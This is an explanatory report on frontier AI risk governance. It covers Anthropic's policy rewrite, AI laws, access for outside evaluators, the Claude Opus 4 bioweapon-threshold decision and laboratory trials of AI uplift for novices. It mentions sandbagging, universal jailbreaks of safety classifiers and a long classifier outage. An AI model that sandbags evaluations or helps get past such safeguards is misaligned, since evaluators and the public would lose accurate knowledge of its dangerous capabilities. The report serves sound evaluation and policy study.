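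### Anthropic's move from fixed commitments to risk reports

Anthropic built its original policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to have a certain set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, recalls in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. If a company could not train its next model without them, it would have a strong reason to build them.

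The rewrite took effect in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, but gave three reasons why fixed commitments had not worked as hoped.

Thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but being unable to rule out a high risk was a weak argument for other companies or governments to do the same.

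Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and some of the safeguards the policy envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

These reasons stem from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to resist theft by state attackers is now among the industry recommendations.

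Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the old commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company says it will grade openly. Risk Reports describe the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if safeguards were missing. Now it has to defend its decision to readers, and the pressure on it depends on how they respond.

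The policy still requires delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation holds, which makes these commitments hard to enforce.

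Williams and Freund's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative". They object that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown publicly that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk too high but justifies release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable in return.

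On reflection, they came to a more favourable view. A footnote in the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt.

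Later events give some support to this argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A company may find it easier to declare that it has met a threshold when doing so no longer forces it to halt. At the end of that month, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So the company was willing to hold models back even after dropping its general commitment to do so. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause, because the company can also choose when to end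 it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The Act does not prescribe any particular test or threshold, and it does not require outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

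The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who sign must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. When testing a model, they must elicit at least as much capability as realistic misusers could, and they must guard against sandbagging.

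Signatories to the Code must also have independent outside evaluators test a model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but they must then treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, far longer than some outside evaluators now get before a launch.

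OpenAI puts these duties into its own terms in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the company's older *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the upper two of the new framework's three levels for biological and chemical weapons match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. OpenAI has therefore not set a lower threshold for ability, even though the bar for harm is much lower. The new framework also covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but OpenAI expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release. The company says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

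### What outside evaluators can see

An outside test is only as good as the evaluator's access. The Code of Practice calls for adequate access without defining it precisely, so Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels:

- **AL1:** "black-box" access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model.
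- **AL2:** "grey-box" access, which opens up part of the model's workings, with substantial information.
- **AL3:** "white-box" access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information.

An evaluator's access to a model affects what the evaluator can conclude. An evaluator who can only send prompts, for instance, cannot train the model on the test task to counter sandbagging. One who does not know how the developer trained the model may not know where to look for problems. But more access is riskier for the developer, which has to trust outsiders with a system that others would like to steal or copy.

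Since October 2026 some evaluators have worked inside AI companies as well as testing their models. That month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

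Embedded staff can examine evidence that no test of a finished model would provide, such as how much a company's own researchers gain from AI, but they may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the argument.

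### Companies as their own examiners

The most general objection to the frameworks is that the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". It sets its own goals, assesses its progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires an independent review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, although its trust can also request a review.

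Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a company grading its own progress. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. In October, it declared the goal complete, three months early, based on its own comparison. The goal was specific enough for someone else to check, but Anthropic's plan called only for a report by the company itself.

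Revisions raise a similar concern. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic changed its definition of the automated-research threshold twice and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once. Vague wording can have the same effect. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) praises the new framework's clearer structure but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Google's standard of "acceptable" risk also leaves room for judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

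The companies reply that they have to revise their frameworks because the science keeps changing. Anthropic found in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. Anthropic also points to its internal checks, under which at least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report and staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside party reviews compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year, but does not consider whether the company's decisions were right.

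These are good reasons to let thresholds change, but they do not show that the developer should decide when a model has crossed them. An outside body could apply whatever definition was current. A developer and an outside reviewer can disagree even when both have seen the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

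Anthropic largely accepts the principle, writing in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. But it says that no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews exist yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help to create them by committing to use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development.

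## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it did not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It applied the safeguards that its policy required for a model that could, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All earlier Claude models had run under the less strict ASL-2. Anthropic's chief scientist said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make bioweapons, according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME*.

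### The threshold

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches it when it has "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, acquiring or using such weapons. An undergraduate science degree is one example of a basic background. Anthropic compares what people could achieve with the model's help to what they could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

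Anthropic ran its own tests only on biology, mainly on agents that could cause a pandemic. For chemical weapons, it drew on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. A US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results.

In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it is harder and usually involves human participants. Most of the tests of Opus 4 were rule-out tests. A high score on one of these removes a reason for thinking the model is safe, but does not prove that it is dangerous.

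### The planning trial

The trial with human participants measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with extended reasoning and research tools, and with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

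The control group scored 25% on average (± 13 points). The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, scored 42% (± 11), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Uplift, which is a group's score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53. All participants still made critical errors in their plans.

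Anthropic had judged that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but the company decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous ability.

That caution was reasonable for such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have given an uplift of 2.8. A difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily arise from which eight or ten people were chosen to take part.

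The higher ratio is harder to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached the worrying ratio in this trial. They also object that Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind the two ratios. Some secrecy may be necessary to avoid helping attackers, but they doubt that the range of possible scores needs to be secret.

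Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker stand-in for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. Even so, the result differed from those of earlier studies. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* reports that a trial of Meta's Llama 3 also found no significant uplift.

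### Question sets, agent tasks and expert probing

The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's standard for concern | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks for an agent | Below 0.5 rules the ability out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72, with five attempts at each |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
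| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | No full success |
| Three days of probing by biosecurity specialists | A written judgement, with no fixed score | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors remaining |

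The agent tasks and the expert probing gave the most cause for concern. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task and came close on the other. Some of the outside specialists told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. But they found errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding.

By contrast, Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than two earlier Claude models, beating the experts on one fewer question, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The virology questions with images no longer helped settle the matter, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts and Anthropic considered the test saturated.

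Anthropic did rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold, and released it under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64 on the virology tasks, in the range where the company's rules called for further evaluation, so the decision depended on a judgement about all the evidence together. The planning trial was weaker evidence because it had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

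The company also ruled out that Opus 4 had reached a higher threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. A specialist who spent two days probing the model found it about as capable in this respect as Sonnet 3.7, which was far below that threshold.

### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, and before the results for its next most advanced model were in, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards to that model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start learning from their faults.

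The case for this policy depends on the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If Anthropic adds safeguards to a harmless model, it spends money on computing and staff, and some legitimate users cannot get answers. If it leaves them off a dangerous model, it may contribute to a biological attack that causes mass deaths. Anthropic considers such an attack unlikely but thinks its effects could be enormous. For scale, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States alone.

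Suppose the safeguards cost C, and would prevent expected harm D if the model is over the threshold. If p is the probability that it is over, the safeguards are worth adding when

pD > C, or p > C/D

If the burden of the safeguards is a hundredth of the harm they would prevent, they are worth adding whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. Suppose the developer starts with p at 20% and runs a test that all harmless models pass, but one in ten dangerous models also passes. If the model passes, p falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, so the safeguards are still worth adding.

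Stronger evidence is expensive to obtain when a model is near the threshold. Inexpensive question sets no longer help because the model already does well on them, and a trial has to measure a much smaller difference. If the control group's 25% is taken as exact, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. The Sonnet 4 group scored 28 points below that and the Opus 4 group only 7. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so with the same variation between participants, a trial would need about 16 times as many people to show that Opus 4 was below 70% as to show it for Sonnet 4.

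Anthropic later stopped trying to make this distinction for its most advanced models. By February 2026, it required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It reserved the planning trial for weaker models, where a reassuring result might justify lighter protection. This saved effort but left less evidence about how much the newer models could help an attacker. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could report only the 2025 trial result for Opus 4.

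Ho and Berg thought the decision on Opus 4 largely justified. They did not find strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they agreed that the tests could not rule it out. They considered a poor score on the public question sets reassuring, but thought a good score was ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real task.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it gave ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, its "High" rating for biology and chemistry and added safeguards as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said the same of GPT-5 in August, as Forecasting AI Futures reports. OpenAI's threshold closely resembles Anthropic's, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021 instead of 2023. The earlier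 baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, because help that chatbots could already give in 2023 also counts towards it.

### The safeguards and their cost to users

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful content in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited use, clearly acceptable use, and use that might be acceptable but was relevant to the threat.

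The company expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which could supply such sustained help, rather than trying to hide every individual fact. It also paid outsiders to find these jailbreaks, offering up to $45,000 each by early 2026.

The classifiers would not help if someone stole the model and ran it without them. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company used more than 100 security controls against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Because the model's files are so large, copying them at that speed would take a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. The controls are mainly meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing.

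Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and moderately increase its computing costs. Biologists were especially likely to be affected, so the company allowed vetted organisations to apply for exemptions. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also offered its models without these classifiers on classified US government networks. Exemptions reduce the disruption from false alarms, but an attacker could exploit one by stealing an approved user's credentials.

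Biologists have lost more to safeguards as the models have become more useful to them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that requests on subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design go to another model, Opus 5, instead of Fable 5. As a result, Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic plans to give approved users access to Fable 5's abilities in these subjects.

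### The risk reports of 2026

At launch, Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In its February 2026 report, the company still had no firm answer and said that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold. Scores had continued to rise. Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.91 on the virology task where Opus 4 had scored 0.72. But Anthropic remained unsure how skilled attackers would be, how much hands-on experience they would need, and how well its safe substitute tasks represented the dangerous ones.

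Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". For its strongest models, this rating depended on safeguards, because the company could no longer argue that the models lacked the ability to help with such weapons. It knew of no universal jailbreak made public since May 2025, though it had taken longer than hoped to fix those its testers found privately. Anthropic said in a footnote that a period when the classifiers were down and models answered harmful questions would be worse than one when a jailbreak was available, but it expected such outages to be rare.

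When that report came out, the classifiers were in fact off on one part of Anthropic's systems. In August, Anthropic disclosed that they had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so nobody received a warning.

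Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197, most of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. This is fairly good evidence that no large-scale misuse occurred, provided Sonnet 5 missed few harmful conversations. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

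The company nevertheless revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and said that other, similar problems were now more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on the security blog ai.rud.is, argues that such a long failure "is not a minor incident regardless of outcome". A company that releases a model relying on safeguards to contain a dangerous ability has to check that they are working everywhere people can use the model, and capability tests cannot show this.

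According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic now treats several models as meeting the original threshold of being able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The remaining dispute is about novel weapons, which could do more damage than any known agent.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new definition. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that substituting for expertise is a reasonable main concern but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help. MCNAIR urges the company to develop new tests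 for this threshold with outside groups, expand its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

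## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 depended on written answers, written plans and computer tasks. Making a virus also takes weeks of physical laboratory work, and a person with good instructions can still fail at it. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help untrained people with that work. Although models were by then outscoring virologists on written tests, novices who could use them completed the trial's main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

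### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. If each statement is as likely to be true as false, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. The experts who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They averaged only 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its standard for Opus 4. OpenAI's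 o3 model did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

A score like that shows that a model can provide knowledge that few specialists have. But the experts who wrote the questions had already identified each problem and described it in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then carry it out.

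AISI's results are similar. On its open-ended troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did, with the best scoring almost 90% higher than the experts. AISI also grades laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them could work. This laboratory check is better evidence than scores on a question set, but it does not show that a novice could follow the protocols. AISI's trial with non-experts does not show this either, because participants only had to write a protocol.

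Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of written and computer-based problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so novices often didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability even when they only had to answer questions.

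### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston for the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

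Participants had five tasks, which together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They first learned to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three tasks, the core ones, were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and using cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. The fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA.

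The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instruction in the techniques. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. One of these was Opus 4, which had raised scores for written plans 2.5-fold in Anthropic's own trial. All participants had four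 hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
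| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result depends on a difference of one person. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. But the difference in success rates was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions. The remaining participants may differ between the two groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone.

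Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached every step except completing the plasmid task. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but not to have helped many more of them finish. This could matter for a determined attacker with more than eight weeks, since someone who reaches the last step may eventually complete it.

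The overall result surprised most of the specialists who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 people. Their median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and were less accurate than the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about many subjects.

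### What the null result excludes

The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for these novices and these models. But AI could still have doubled their chance of success or reduced it.

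The trial was too small for its purpose because so few people succeeded. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12.4% with AI. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that doubling would take about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

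Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. This estimate uses much more information than nine completions provide, but the researchers chose the statistical model after seeing the results. The estimate also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on the others. It applies to a single task, whereas an attacker has to complete a series of them.

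Small gains on single tasks can compound over a series. Suppose a project has three stages, and a novice has an independent 40% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, close to the rate in the internet group. If AI raises each chance to 50%, a 1.25-fold improvement, the chance of passing all three nearly doubles, to 12.5%. A trial of this size would probably not detect that change.

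But success in a series of tasks is also limited by the hardest one. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed the plasmid task, so at most 16% of the group could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had managed the other two.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Many biologists expected the obstacle to be tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A chatbot that answers in text may teach such skill poorly, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

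Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult for this reason. Novices can evidently learn some of this skill within weeks from videos and repeated attempts. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

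Novices may also not know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask a model precise questions and spot wrong answers, while beginners often can't do either. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, confidence in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who could not use them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they are better at asking questions and spotting errors.

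In the Active Site trial, the amount of model use did not predict success at cell culture, as it might have if poor use of the models were the main problem. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report gave no success rates for these studies, so they are hard to compare with the Active Site trial. Neither result settles whether using a model more helps, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, and more motivated people may both ask more and work harder, which would exaggerate one.

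*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis, suggests a simpler explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the plasmid task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

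But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. This left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, up from 21% in the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, who might not have done as well even with correct advice.

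AISI noticed a related weakness in 2025, when models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid but struggled to put them together in the right order. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written questions. If bad advice caused much of the failure, newer models could help novices much more. A lack of manual skill would be slower to change. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already outperform the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks, and automation could reduce the need for manual skill.

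Written tests missed these mistakes partly because their problems are tidier than those in a laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI explains in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may not capture. Tests like this can come closer to real laboratory work, but they still don't measure how a novice performs with the model's help.

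### Measuring the distance to harm

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. On the marginal-risk view, what matters for safety is how much a model adds to what a particular person or group could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes an attacker's expertise, money, materials and equipment as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which an attack becomes feasible. A model adds some rungs, and a test should measure how much closer they bring a given attacker to the gate.

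Evaluators have to name the harmful outcome, the attacker, the obstacle that the model is supposed to remove and the obstacles that remain. The Active Site trial meets part of this standard, since it had a defined group of users and a comparison with what they could do without AI. But Active Site simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. The completion rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many novices could make a dangerous virus.

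Estimates of marginal risk also depend on whether they compare relative or absolute gains in success. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and a trained biologist's from 30% to 40%. The novice's chance grows fivefold, compared with a third for the biologist, but the biologist's gain of 10 percentage points adds as much to the expected number of successful attacks as the gains of 25 novices. The total increase therefore depends on how many people of each kind would try, and a trial with novices cannot determine it. CSIS expects AI to matter more for well-equipped laboratories and skilled insiders than for an amateur who lacks materials and training.

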